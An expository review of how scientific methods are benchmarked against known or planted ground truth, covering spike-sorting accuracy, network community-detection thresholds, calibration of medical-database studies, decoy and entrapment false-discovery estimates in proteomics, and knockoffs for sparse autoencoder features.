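The neuron's accuracy score is 73%, which comes from unit A, with 80% recall and 89% precision. Units B and C don't affect the score. If B's 18 spikes are among the 20 that A missed, merging A and B would give 98 matched spikes, 2 missed and 10 false, for an accuracy of 89%. In that case, the sorter detected almost all of the neuron's spikes but split them between two units.

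Accuracy alone doesn't reveal the type of mistake. A neuron scores 50% if the sorter splits its spikes equally between two units, and also if the sorter merges it with an equally active neuron. Precision and recall distinguish the two, because splitting halves recall and leaves precision at 100%, while merging does the opposite. Pachitariu and colleagues saw splitting when they simulated a probe that suddenly jumped. Many neurons scored exactly 50% because the sorters had treated the spikes before and after the jump as coming from different cells.

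The leftover units need further categories. The first version of *Opening the black box* (Garcia and colleagues, April 2026) counts a neuron as well detected if its accuracy is at least 80%, and a unit as a false positive if its agreement with every true neuron is below 20%. By that rule unit B is a false positive, even though all its spikes came from a real cell. Pachitariu and colleagues suspect that most of the false-positive units in their tests were fragments of this kind.

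### SpikeForest's ten sorters

Magland and colleagues used best-match scoring to compare ten sorters on 650 recordings from eleven laboratories. The recordings contained about 35,000 known neurons. Nearly all of these neurons must have been simulated, since each paired recording contributes only one.

No sorter came first in every set of recordings. IronClust, KiloSort2, MountainSort4 and SpyKING CIRCUS were each among the most accurate in at least six sets. The ranking also depended on the measure. SpyKING CIRCUS was among the best in ten sets by average accuracy on neurons with strong signals, but ranked much lower by the number of neurons sorted with an accuracy above 0.8. Chance mattered too, because one paired set had only 11 neurons that any sorter could find. Splitting one of them could change a sorter's average by 0.05 and decide which sorter came first.

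Magland and colleagues also had to decide how to score a sorter on a recording where it had crashed. Ignoring the recording would reward sorters for crashing on difficult recordings, while a score of zero would make the sorter look worse than it was. They instead estimated the missing score from how the other sorters had done on that recording.

SpikeForest did not report false-positive units, so a sorter could output any number of nonexistent neurons without penalty. KiloSort2 produced the most false-positive units on the simulated recordings, but its published scores did not reflect this. Magland and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and planned to add a measure of false-positive units for simulations.

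Scores that cover only the units a sorter found can also hide the neurons it missed. *RT-Sort* reports an average precision of 97.3% for a sorter that looks for spikes travelling along a neuron, but that figure covers only the 120 units the sorter found in a simulation of 250 neurons. *RT-Sort* says strict detection rules probably explain the missed neurons.

The other weakness was that developers had access to the test data. The developers of IronClust, SpyKING CIRCUS, HerdingSpikes2 and Tridesclous had used SpikeForest to improve their software, and the first two sorters were among the four leaders. Magland and colleagues reply that nobody could easily overfit 650 varied recordings by adjusting a few dozen parameters, and that an attempt would be visible in the public code. This is a good answer to the worry about memorising particular recordings, but a less convincing defence of the rankings,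 because developers who had tuned their sorters on the database still had an advantage over those who hadn't. They may also have tuned them to simplifications that the simulators share.

Other sorters had advantages of their own. One of the simulated sets came with KiloSort2, and MountainSort4 did best on a set that its developers had used while building it. (That set had no ground truth, only three versions sorted by hand.)

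Magland and colleagues also used SpikeForest to check the indirect measures of quality that laboratories rely on when they have no ground truth. Two of these are the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of a unit's spikes relative to the background, and how often two of the unit's spikes come closer together than a single neuron could fire. On one simulated set, both measures predicted accuracy for IronClust, but neither did for KiloSort2 or MountainSort4, for which only the unit's firing rate was informative. A rule for discarding bad units may therefore stop working when a laboratory changes its sorter.

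### When simulated and real recordings disagree

Simulated and paired recordings can favour different sorters. In SpikeForest, KiloSort2 had a higher average accuracy than its predecessor, KiloSort, especially on paired recordings. On simulated recordings, particularly those from four-wire probes called tetrodes, KiloSort found more neurons with an accuracy above 0.8. The two results use different measures, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they could easily lead two laboratories to choose different versions.

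The sorters' errors also differed between real and simulated recordings. On paired and hand-sorted recordings, precision was generally much lower than recall, so false spikes were a bigger problem than missed ones. Precision was often the higher of the two on simulated recordings. Magland and colleagues take this as a sign that even sophisticated simulations may not reproduce the firing patterns and noise of real recordings.

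A longer-running disagreement concerns whether Kilosort reports neurons that don't exist. Buccino and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting*, ran six sorters on a MEArec simulation of 250 neurons. Pachitariu and colleagues, who develop Kilosort, argue that it seemed to report so many false positives because this kind of simulation produces spike shapes unlike those of real neurons. In their own simulations, built from real spike shapes, Kilosort4 produced about as many false-positive units as other sorters. When the probe moved, it found 80–90% of the neurons, while IronClust, the closest competitor from another team, found about 50%.

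Garcia and colleagues partly accept the objection, because nearly all the available cell models come from experiments on tissue outside the body, which changes how neurons behave. But their own simulator generates spikes from a simple formula instead of those models, and Kilosort4 still produced many false positives on its recordings, especially when the probe moved. The formula may be unrealistic in other ways. Pachitariu and colleagues counted only units that passed a quality check, as a careful user would, while Garcia and colleagues counted every unit that Kilosort4 reported. This difference alone could explain much of the disagreement.

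In both cases, the team that built the simulation also built the sorter that did best on it. Mangul and colleagues call this the self-assessment trap, though it doesn't make either result wrong.

### Testing one stage at a time

An overall score doesn't show which step of spike sorting missed a neuron, so Garcia and colleagues tested the steps separately. They gave clustering and template matching perfect input so that any errors had to come from the step being tested. Their main simulations were 30-minute recordings of 500 neurons on a probe like the Neuropixels 1.0.

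In the clustering test, four algorithms received the exact time of every spike. The best one found only 420 of the 500 neurons. Better spike detection could not have helped it find the other 80, because it already had every spike. The algorithms mostly missed neurons with weak signals, and a low firing rate mattered less.

Detection had problems too. A common method, which looks for peaks above a threshold, missed most of the small spikes. Searching for typical spike shapes found more of them, but it too began to miss spikes once the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 20, which is still a fairly strong signal. Garcia and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, since template matching can still find missed spikes later.

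Probe movement, or drift, harmed spike sorting the most. Garcia and colleagues made two versions of each recording, with the same neurons firing at the same times. The probe stayed still in one version. In the other it moved, and software corrected for the movement. A perfect correction would have made the two versions identical, but clustering and template matching both did much worse on the corrected version.

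Garcia and colleagues then looked for the cause. Software can estimate the movement accurately, and earlier work had found that sorters do badly even when given the true movement. They therefore tested the correction itself, which interpolates between neighbouring sites to estimate what each site would have recorded if the probe had stayed still. Interpolating the templates instead of the recording gave about the same accuracy. Giving the software the exact template for every position of the probe, which is possible only in a simulation, worked better, but not as well as keeping the probe still. These comparisons showed that interpolation causes some of the loss in accuracy and that some remains even with perfect templates, whereas an end-to-end test would have shown only that accuracy fell.

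The result has a practical use. Garcia and colleagues recommend that experimenters turn the correction off when the estimated movement is below 10 micrometres.

Testing each stage separately can also identify a good component in a sorter that performs badly overall. Magland and colleagues left the sorter YASS out of SpikeForest because its results were so poor that they suspected an installation problem. But when Garcia and colleagues tested template matching separately, YASS's method separated overlapping spikes best. They combined it with detection from Kilosort and clustering from MountainSort to make a new sorter, Lupin, which outperformed Kilosort4 on their main simulations.

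The weakness of this approach is that steps interact. Pachitariu and colleagues switched off parts of Kilosort4 one at a time. Removing drift correction altogether had a strong effect, but removing only its ability to handle movement that differs along the probe changed very little, even though the simulations contained a lot of such movement. They think the clustering step may have compensated. A stage test measures what a step loses when its input is perfect, but an experiment like theirs is needed to find out whether the rest of the sorter can make up for the loss.

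Choosing the best performer at each stage also risks overfitting to the test, as a reviewer of the April version warned. That version used only ten-minute recordings and one type of probe, and another reviewer calculated that its least active neurons would fire only about 60 times in that time. For the published version, Garcia and colleagues lengthened the recordings and added four more probe layouts and three real recordings.

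On the real recordings, Lupin found about as many good units as Kilosort4 and fewer noisy ones, a smaller lead than in the main simulations. These recordings had no ground truth, so Garcia and colleagues had to rely on automatic quality-control programs. Two of these programs had been developed using neurons sorted by Kilosort, which could have favoured Kilosort4.

### Errors that follow a pattern

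In the tests described so far, every missed neuron counted equally. Laquitaine and colleagues, in *Spike sorting biases and information loss in a detailed cortical model*, asked how much sorting errors matter to someone studying the brain. They simulated a circuit of connected cortical neurons of many types, at rest and responding to stimuli, and recorded it with virtual copies of two real probes.

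The sorters isolated only about 10% of the neurons within 50 micrometres of the probe. This is far below the success rates in the other simulations, perhaps partly because the studies differed in which neurons they scored the sorters on. Pachitariu and colleagues, for example, included 600 units with weaker signals as background and did not score the sorters on them.

Laquitaine and colleagues then tested how well the sorted activity distinguished between stimuli. The sorters were more likely to find some neurons than others, depending on a neuron's firing rate, its layer in the cortex, how far its spikes spread and whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. These biases reduced the ability to tell stimuli apart by nearly half, while the small number of neurons made no difference. Recall does not measure such biases, because a random sample of the same size would also have a recall of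 10%.

Most earlier tests had used simulations, anaesthetised animals or tissue outside the body. For *Systematic Spike Sorting Errors Revealed by Juxtacellular Ground Truth*, Saccomano, Khaghani and colleagues (2026) made paired recordings in awake mice. They found patterns in the errors on real recordings too, and concluded that the usual benchmarks probably overestimate how well sorters work in the awake brain.

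Missed spikes were concentrated when a burst coincided with spikes from other neurons. The sorters seemed to have detected most of them but assigned them to other units. Merging units fixed this kind of mistake in the example of units A and B, but usually could not in the mice, because the other units contained too many spikes from other neurons. About half of the false spikes probably came from overlaps that the sorter had resolved wrongly.

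Because such errors depend on when other neurons fire, they can make the firing of two cells appear related in time. A simple simulation may not reveal this. For example, in the MEArec recording that Buccino and colleagues used, every neuron fired independently, so spikes overlapped only by chance.

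## What do planted signals in statistics show about what can be detected?

When a spike sorter misses a faint neuron, the software may be poor, or the recording may hold too little information for any software to identify that neuron. An accuracy score doesn't show which. In a few statistical problems, researchers can tell whether the method or the data is the limit, because mathematicians have proved how strong a signal must be before any method can find it.

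To test a method with planted signals, the experimenter generates random data containing a signal of known strength, runs the method and notes whether it finds the signal. Repeating this many times at several strengths gives a curve that rises from the method's false-alarm rate towards 100%. For example, a rule might classify a coin as biased if 100 flips give at least 61 heads or at most 39. It misclassifies a fair coin about 4% of the time. It detects the bias in 46% of trials when the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and in 98% when it lands heads 70% of the time. The curve shows that the detection limit for 95% reliability is about 68% heads. But the curve describes only this rule and this number of flips, so it can't show whether a better rule exists.

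### Two hidden groups in a network

A search program can find groups that look convincing in a random network, because there are so many ways to divide a network in two that some will look good by chance. Moore (2017), in *The Computer Science and Physics of Community Detection*, imagines a sociologist who believes that the people in a friendship network form two equal groups, when the network is random. A search program divides it so that only 38 of its 300 links run between the groups, and a second run finds a division with only 36. But the two divisions agree about who belongs with whom only about as often as coin flips would.

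Researchers plant the groups to study what a method can find. They assign each of n people to one of two groups at random, then link each pair with probability c_in/n if the two are in the same group and c_out/n if they are not. A person therefore has on average c_in/2 links within their own group and c_out/2 to the other. The network is *sparse*, meaning these averages stay the same however large n becomes. The method is given only the links. Some people have no links, so no method could sort everyone correctly, and a method counts as successful if it sorts people noticeably better than guessing would.

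In a large network of this kind, no method can beat guessing unless

(c_in − c_out)² > 2(c_in + c_out).

If c_in is 8 and c_out is 2, people have on average four links within their group and one outside it. The left side is 36 and the right side is 20, so the groups are detectable. If c_in is 6 and c_out is 4, people still have five links on average, three inside and two outside. But the left side is 4 and the right side is still 20, so no method can find the groups.

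To see where the threshold comes from, suppose we want to guess one person's group and we know the group of everyone exactly two links away. In the first network there are about 25 such people, of whom 17 share the person's group and 8 do not, a surplus of 9. Random variation in a count of 25 is about √25, or 5. Three links away, the surplus is 27 and the variation about 11, so the surplus is growing faster than the variation. In the second network the surplus is 1 at every distance, while the variation grows as it does in the first. In general, at a distance of r links, the surplus is ((c_in − c_out)/2)^r and the variation is about ((c_in + c_out)/2)^(r/2), so the surplus grows faster exactly when the inequality holds.

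Evans and colleagues proved in 2000 that methods of using this information other than counting also fail below the threshold. The real problem is even harder, because we don't know the distant people's groups.

Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks*, predicted the threshold using non-rigorous methods from statistical physics. Mossel, Neeman and Sly (2012), in *Reconstruction and Estimation in the Planted Partition Model*, proved that no method can beat guessing at or below the threshold. They also showed that, below it, no test can reliably distinguish the network from a purely random one with the same average number of links. In *A Proof Of The Block Model Threshold Conjecture* (2013), they proved the other half of the prediction by constructing an efficient method that beats guessing above the threshold. Laurent Massoulié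 proved this half independently.

So a tool is not wrong to find no groups in the 6-and-4 network, and any two groups it reports are noise. Adding more people doesn't help, because each newcomer also has only about five links. The experimenter would need many more links per person. Even with five times as many (30 and 20), the two sides of the inequality are only equal, at 100.

Knowing the limit also shows when a miss *is* the tool's fault. Spectral methods write the links as a table of ones and zeros, with a row and a column for each person, and use the table's strongest patterns to divide the people. *Spectral redemption* (2013) reports that the standard version fails when c_in is 5 and c_out is 1, even though the groups are detectable because 16 exceeds 12. In a sparse network, the strongest patterns centre on the few people who happen to have the most links, which hides the pattern made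 by the groups. The paper's remedy is to count only paths that never go straight back along the link they just used, which stops the counts from piling up around people with many links.

The paper then varies the strength of the signal in networks of 100,000 people with three links each on average. The threshold is where c_in exceeds c_out by 3.46. The new method beats guessing almost down to this point, while four standard ones do no better than chance until the signal is well above it. In a separate test with three groups, the new method scores 0.71 and the old one 0.006, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Someone who had tried only the standard methods could easily have concluded that the groups were undetectable. *Network community detection via neural embeddings* (2023) reports that node2vec, which uses a neural network to turn each member of a network into a point in space,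 can in principle reach the same limit.

With more groups, a method can miss them for a third reason. Decelle and colleagues predicted that with five or more groups there is a zone where the links contain enough information to find the groups, but no method can do it in a reasonable time. In *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees*, Mossel, Sly and Sohn (2022) proved that no such zone exists with three or four groups if people have enough links on average. Where people favour their own group, Decelle and colleagues expect the zone to be too narrow to matter much in practice.

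Decelle and colleagues' method also offers some protection against finding groups that exist only by chance. It averages over all the plausible divisions, rather than picking the single best one, to estimate the probability that each person belongs to each group. When there are no real groups, the plausible divisions differ so much that these probabilities come out equal.

### Labels on real networks

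All of this relies on knowing how the network arose. For real networks, researchers have often judged a method by how well its groups matched labels that came with the data, such as people's ethnicity or the known functions of genes. *Community detection in networks* (2014) compared the groups from popular methods with such labels across a collection of datasets, and every method matched them poorly.

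Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, argue that metadata labels are not ground truth. If the groups a method finds don't match the labels, there are several possible explanations, and the test can't show which is right. The method may be bad, as most researchers assume, but the labels may also be unrelated to the links or describe a different aspect of the network from the one the method found. The network may also have no detectable groups.

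Their main example is a karate club with 34 members that split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers often test methods by checking whether they recover the factions from the members' friendships. Under the standard planted-group model, the most likely division separates leaders from followers and matches the factions poorly. A version that accounts for some people having more friends than others matches the factions better, so it seems to be the better model. But if the anthropologist who studied the club had recorded its four officers instead of the factions, the ranking of the two models might have been reversed, even though the friendships would have been the same.

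Even the faction labels are less reliable than they seem. One member supported the president but joined the instructor's faction because he was two weeks from his black-belt exam and would otherwise have had to start again as a novice. In another popular test network of American college football teams, the labels came from a different season than the games.

Peel and colleagues also prove that all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem of this kind. The average gives equal weight to every conceivable way of matching networks to groups, including many that nobody would ever encounter, and they accept that one method may well be best for a particular kind of network. The argument about labels matters more in practice. They conclude that only synthetic networks allow an objective measurement of performance.

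### Invented side effects in real medical records

Researchers who study medical databases compromise by planting a known signal in real records. They want to know whether a drug raises the risk of some outcome, but the people who take the drug may differ from those who don't, and that difference can look like an effect of the drug. This problem is called *confounding*. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the usual calculation allows only for chance. Chance matters little in a database of millions, so the interval can be very narrow and still miss the true value.

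In *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* (2018), Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues repeated four published studies of bleeding, two on the blood thinners dabigatran and warfarin and two on a class of antidepressants. For each study they chose 50 negative controls, outcomes they believed the drugs do not affect. One was ingrowing nails, for which the true risk ratio between dabigatran and warfarin should be 1.

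They then turned negative controls into positive ones by adding invented cases. If n patients had ingrowing nails while taking dabigatran, adding n more cases doubles the risk and makes the true ratio 2. They created ratios of 1.5, 2 and 4 this way. Real positive controls would have been less useful, because few exist, nobody knows the exact size of their effects, and doctors who know about a side effect take steps to prevent it.

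Real cases are more common in some kinds of patient, so adding the invented cases at random would have made the test too easy. Schuemie and colleagues instead used thousands of recorded details to predict each patient's chance of the outcome, and distributed the invented cases according to those predictions. For ingrowing nails, the best predictors included an earlier fungal nail infection and being female.

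The controls reveal how far off a study's estimates tend to be. Working with the logarithms of the risk ratios, Schuemie and colleagues fitted a line,

average estimate = a + b × true value,

and also modelled how much the estimates scatter around it beyond what chance would produce. A study without bias has a = 0 and b = 1. In the antidepressant study that compared patients who bled with patients who didn't, a was 0.32 and b was 0.95. A harmless drug would therefore typically seem to raise the risk by 38%. An estimated ratio of 2 would shrink to about 1.5 after calibration, with an interval from about 1.0 to 2.1 even if the database were infinitely large.

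The table gives the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true ratio, before and after calibration.

| Repeated study | Ratio 1, before | Ratio 1, after | Ratio 4, before | Ratio 4, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners, no adjustment for confounding | 47% | 98% | 22% | 98% |
| Blood thinners, similar patients matched | 88% | 94% | 84% | 96% |
| Antidepressants, patients with and without bleeding | 30% | 96% | 6% | 91% |
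| Antidepressants, each patient on and off the drug | 60% | 92% | 38% | 94% |

Coverage stayed close to 95% when Schuemie and colleagues calibrated each control using only the others. But they made all the positive controls the same way, so this check could not show whether invented cases behave like real side effects.

Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge that the invented cases may differ from real ones because they follow only what the database records. If it does not record smoking, for example, and smoking causes the outcome, real cases will be more common among smokers than the records predict, but the invented cases will not reflect this. The positive controls may then contain too little confounding, and the calibration may underestimate the error. They argue that correcting for the errors one can measure, even imperfectly, is better than ignoring them all.

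In *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022) tested the calibration on simulated patients with an unrecorded confounder. Before calibration, 31% of the intervals contained the true effect. When the confounder also affected the negative controls, calibration raised this share to between 79% and 91%, mostly by making the intervals four or five times as wide. When the confounder didn't affect the controls, the share rose only to 36%.

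This supports the reply only when the controls share the confounding of the outcome under study, and in practice nobody can check that they do. *Method Validity*, from OHDSI, the research network behind the method, calls the structure of real confounding unknowable and recommends using many negative controls instead of looking for a perfect one. In the simulations, though, adding more controls helped little when they were unsuitable. Going from five to 30 raised coverage by only one percentage point, compared with five or six when the controls were suitable.

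A critic on the network's forum raised a different problem, in the thread *Concern about the construction of the positive controls in the empirical CI calibration paper*. Databases miss some cases. Suppose 200 patients on a drug had an outcome, the database recorded 100 of them, and the experimenter adds 100 invented records. If those records stand for 200 patients, half of them unrecorded, the total rises from 200 to 400 and the true ratio is 2. If they stand for only 100 patients, the total rises to 300 and the true ratio is 1.5. The calibration assumes the first case, which the critic called arbitrary. The defence in the same thread is that negative controls alone can't show how a method behaves when a drug does have an effect, and that the invented cases preserve as much as possible of the error that differs between the two groups of patients. That explains why the method needs positive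 controls, but it doesn't justify the assumption about missing records.

Some researchers have since stopped inventing cases. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* uses 160 negative controls and creates positive controls by shifting each negative control's estimate by the desired effect. This avoids deciding which patients receive invented cases. But the shifted estimate has the same error as the original, so these controls can't reveal errors that change with the size of the effect.

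### Simulations that flatter

Methods can look better in simulations than they are, partly because a fully simulated dataset has no unrecorded confounders unless someone adds them. The model behind a simulation can also favour some methods, as Mangul and colleagues pointed out. For example, the best methods for finding planted groups are the best on networks generated by the planted-group model. That same model fits the karate club network better when the members are divided into leaders and followers than when they are divided into factions. *Splatter*, which introduces a simulator for single-cell RNA sequencing data, warns that many simulations of such data have not been shown to resemble real data.

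Crowell, Morillo Leonardo and colleagues (2023), in *The shaky foundations of simulating single-cell RNA sequencing data*, compared such simulators with the real datasets they were meant to imitate. Most simulators introduced artificial effects when simulating complex data, such as several batches containing several types of cell. Methods for combining batches looked better on simulated data than they should have, and the rankings of methods for grouping cells were potentially unreliable. They also found that it is generally unknown which summary statistics must match the real data for a comparison of methods to be trustworthy, even though developers usually defend a simulator by showing that a list of these statistics matches.

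Researchers can also mislead themselves with a good simulator. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) describes how statisticians invented a prediction method they had no reason to think was an improvement, then showed how easily selective choices about the simulation and its reporting could make it appear to beat established methods. Each choice may look reasonable on its own. In the network problem, for example, a developer could test a standard spectral method only on networks with many links per person, where it works down to the threshold, and never discover that it fails on sparse ones. The statisticians recommend publishing a simulation's plan before running it, which would stop a developer from choosing the conditions after seeing the results, though the plan could still specify an unrealistic simulator.

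## How can false discoveries be counted when most of the truth is unknown?

Researchers in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, can estimate how often their software is wrong without a simulator. When they search real data, they include candidates they know to be false and count how many of these the software reports. The count can't show which of the other findings are false, but it can give a good estimate of how many are.

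### Decoys

A proteomics laboratory cuts the proteins in a sample into short chains called peptides. A mass spectrometer breaks these up and records the masses of the pieces as a *spectrum*. Software then compares each spectrum with a database of peptides that the sample might contain and picks the best match. It picks one even when the right peptide isn't in the database, so it also needs a rule for which matches are good enough to report.

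It does this with *decoys*, fake peptides made by rearranging real ones. *Re-investigating the correctness of decoy-based false discovery rate control in proteomics* (Freestone, Noble and Keich, 2024) gives the example of the peptide PEPTIDE, where each letter stands for an amino acid. One program shuffles it into PTIDEPE, and another reverses all but the last letter to get DITPEPE.

Real peptides, or targets, compete with decoys to be the best match for each spectrum. A wrong match should land on a decoy about as often as on a target. This is the *equal-chance assumption*, and if it holds, the number of decoys in a list of matches is an estimate of the number of wrong targets in it. The software ranks the matches by score and takes the longest list from the top for which

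(D + 1) / T ≤ α,

where D is the number of decoys, T is the number of targets and α is the false discovery rate (FDR) that the user will accept. It then reports only the targets. A list with 1,000 targets and 9 decoys just meets a limit of 1%.

Kong and colleagues, who developed the search program MSFragger, argued that the equal-chance assumption fails in practice. They took spectra from chemically modified peptides and searched them without allowing for the modification, so every match should have been wrong. Targets and decoys should have matched about equally often, but targets outnumbered decoys by 6 to 1 for one modification and 9 to 1 for another. Freestone and colleagues replied that some spectra contain two peptides at once, so a match to the second peptide can be correct. They concluded that the data are not enough to show a general problem with decoys.

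They found a clearer fault in software that learns from the decoys. Many laboratories pass their matches through a program such as Percolator, which trains on the targets and decoys and then re-ranks the matches. Percolator is supposed to score each match using only what it learned from other matches. But when one peptide produces several spectra, some can end up in the training set and others among the matches being scored. Information about which peptides are decoys then leaks into the scores, and the decoys no longer give a fair count of the errors. In a test on a sample with known contents, Percolator apparently exceeded its stated error rate, and a similar program, PeptideProphet, did worse.

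### Entrapment and its formulas

Counting decoys can't reveal this fault, because the software has the decoy labels. *Entrapment* adds a second set of false candidates without labeling them as false for the software. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, worked out what such an experiment can prove.

Suppose the experimenter adds r entrapment peptides for every ordinary peptide in the database, and the software reports N_T ordinary peptides and N_E entrapment peptides. All the entrapment findings are false. If an error is as likely to land on any one ordinary peptide as on any one entrapment peptide, about N_E/r of the ordinary findings are false too. Adding the two gives an estimate of the false discovery proportion (FDP) of the whole list:

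N_E(1 + 1/r) / (N_T + N_E).

Counting only the entrapment findings gives a smaller figure:

N_E / (N_T + N_E).

If the software reports 950 ordinary and 50 entrapment peptides, and r is 1, the first formula gives 100 out of 1,000, or 10%, and the second gives 5%.

The second figure is a lower bound because it includes only known errors. It assumes only that the entrapment peptides are absent from the sample. The first figure is an upper bound on average, because some ordinary peptides really are in the sample and reporting one of those is not an error. But it depends on the equal-chance assumption, and it can be too low if errors land on ordinary peptides more often than on entrapment peptides.

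A tool with a claimed error rate of 1% passes if the upper bound on its actual error rate is below 1% and fails if the lower bound is above 1%. Any other result is inconclusive. Wen and colleagues count an inconclusive result mildly against the tool, because the developers are responsible for showing that their method works.

Wen and colleagues list 17 published entrapment studies and judge that only three used a method that could show a tool's errors stayed within its stated rate. Four of the others relied on the lower bound, which in the example would make a tool with 10% errors appear to have 5%. Eight used a third formula, (N_E/r)/N_T, which estimates the errors that remain after removing the entrapment findings. But the tool's stated rate applies to the whole list, and this formula usually underestimates the errors in it.

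Two of the three acceptable studies had also used the lower bound, but with at least five entrapment peptides for each ordinary one. When r is 5, 50 entrapment findings imply only 10 errors among the ordinary findings, so the formulas give 6% and 5%. But a large r makes most of the database fake, and people don't normally use the software that way.

Wen and colleagues also devised a tighter upper bound for r = 1, which gives each ordinary peptide its own shuffled partner. Let a be the number of reported entrapment peptides whose partners the software did not report, and b the number whose partners it reported with a lower score. The estimate is

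(N_E + a + 2b) / (N_T + N_E).

The software should be equally likely to report either member of a pair by mistake, so if it reports *a* entrapment peptides without their partners, it should also wrongly report about *a* ordinary peptides without theirs. When it wrongly reports both members, each should have the higher score about half the time. If the entrapment peptide scores higher in *b* pairs, there should therefore be about 2*b* pairs in which both are wrong, each containing one false ordinary finding. If 30 of the 50 entrapment peptides in the example had unreported partners and 2 had lower-scoring partners, the estimate would be 50 + 30 + 4 = 84 out of 1,000, or 8.4%. The other 18 had higher-scoring partners, which were probably correct findings.

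Wen and colleagues tested the formulas on a mixture of 18 known proteins. They searched for the peptides of these proteins together with 636 times as many from the castor bean, which was not in the mixture, so that they could count nearly all the errors directly. They then added shuffled peptides to the search as entrapment. Both upper-bound formulas gave estimates close to the direct count, while the third gave one that was much too low.

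### Tools that missed their promised error rates

An older mass spectrometry method picks out individual peptides to break up. *Data-independent acquisition* breaks up everything within a range of masses, so a spectrum contains pieces of many peptides and is harder to interpret. Four search programs for the older kind of data had estimated error rates close to their stated rates. Wen and colleagues then tested three programs for data-independent acquisition on up to ten datasets, at a stated error rate of 1%. The table gives the number of datasets with each result.

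| Program | Peptides: pass / inconclusive / fail | Proteins: pass / inconclusive / fail |
|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | 1 / 8 / 1 | 0 / 3 / 7 |
| Spectronaut | 0 / 9 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 10 |
| EncyclopeDIA | 1 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 4 |

None of the programs consistently controlled its error rate. Peptide error rates were worst in single cells, at an estimated 2.3–4.7% for DIA-NN and 3.8–7.6% for Spectronaut. On one human dataset, EncyclopeDIA's protein error rate was between 6.7% and 9.1%.

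Such errors also distort comparisons between programs, because a program that accepts more false findings appears to find more. On the single-cell data, DIA-NN reported 48% more peptides at its nominal 1% false discovery rate than it would have with a cutoff based on Wen and colleagues' estimate of the rate.

Madej and Lam had objected that it is circular to use shuffled entrapment peptides to test software that uses shuffled decoys. If real errors tend to land on peptides that resemble the right one, both sets of shuffled peptides will miss them, and the software will wrongly pass the test. Wen and colleagues accept that the objection has some merit. But the lower bound only requires that the shuffled peptides are absent from the sample, so the objection does not affect the failures in the table. Taking entrapment peptides from another species is not a simple solution, because those from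 a distant species may have the same weakness as shuffled peptides, and the proteins of a close species may be too similar to those in the sample.

ProteoBench's *DIA Ion Entrapment* has since turned the method into a public benchmark, still at an early stage, where users can submit results. It plots the number of peptides a program finds against how far its estimated error rate exceeds the stated rate, so a program can't look better just by being less strict.

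### Knockoffs

Entrapment checks an error rate after someone has chosen the findings. *Knockoffs*, a statistical method, use a similar idea to choose the findings. Suppose a researcher has measured thousands of variables and wants to know which ones carry information about an outcome that the others don't. The method makes a fake copy of each variable and keeps only the variables that clearly outperform their copies.

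The copies need careful design. Suppose a disease depends on gene A, and gene B tends to be active when A is but has no effect of its own. Shuffling B's values among the patients would make a poor copy, because the real B would still follow A and so would often seem more important than the shuffled one. A proper knockoff of B follows A as closely as B does.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Make a copy of every variable without using the outcome. Swapping any of the variables with their copies must leave the joint distribution of the whole set unchanged.
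2. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the variables and copies together, and measure the importance Z of each variable and Z̃ of its copy.
3. Calculate W = |Z| − |Z̃| for each variable.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of variables with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most q, the chosen FDR. Report the variables with W ≥ t.

A variable with no information of its own is as likely to score below its copy as above it, so its W is equally likely to be negative or positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of these uninformative variables have strongly positive ones. If 5 variables have W below −t and 60 have W above t, the decoy formula gives an estimate of (5 + 1)/60, or 10%. The FDR is guaranteed to stay below q for any relationship between the variables and the outcome, but the researcher has to know how the variables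 are distributed to make correct copies.

### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder features

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on one layer of Pythia-70M. The outcome was whether each of 4,096 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative. Because features far outnumbered sentences, Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active features. With q set to 10%, the procedure selected 129 of them (25%). A classifier reached 77.4% accuracy on the sentences used to train it.

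There are several problems with Enkhbayar's conclusion that about a quarter of the features examined encode information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

Enkhbayar drew the copies from a Gaussian distribution, but SAE features are zero most of the time. One of the ten highest-ranked features was active on only 5.2% of the sentences, and a Gaussian copy of it would be non-zero on practically all of them. Swapping the two would change the joint distribution, which breaks the condition in the first step, so the real FDR may be above 10%. One could check this by making up labels that depend on a few chosen features and counting how many of the method's findings are false.

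Even with perfect copies, the guarantee would apply to the average over repeated analyses, so it would not justify Enkhbayar's statement that at most 10% of these 129 features are false positives. The method also does not show that the other 383 are noise. Some may be too weakly connected with sentiment to pass the threshold, and two features with the same information can make each other redundant.

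Useless features should have a negative W about half the time, and the threshold calculation relies on this. A negative W is therefore no sign that a feature is actively misleading, although Enkhbayar describes the features with the most negative values that way.

More fundamentally, the outcome was a label that people had given each review, not something the model did. A feature can carry information about the label even if the model never uses that feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, distinguish three claims that are easily confused: that a feature predicts sentiment, that changing the feature can steer sentiment, and that the model relies on the feature for its own decisions about sentiment. Each claim needs its own evidence, and knockoffs applied to labels provide evidence only about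 the first.

Testing whether the model relies on a feature requires changing the feature and observing the output. The experimenter also has to separate the effect of the change from the damage caused by the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of the activations. If h is the original activation, z and z′ are the feature values before and after the edit, and D is the SAE's dictionary of directions, then replacing h with

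h + D(z′ − z)

changes only what the edit was meant to change.

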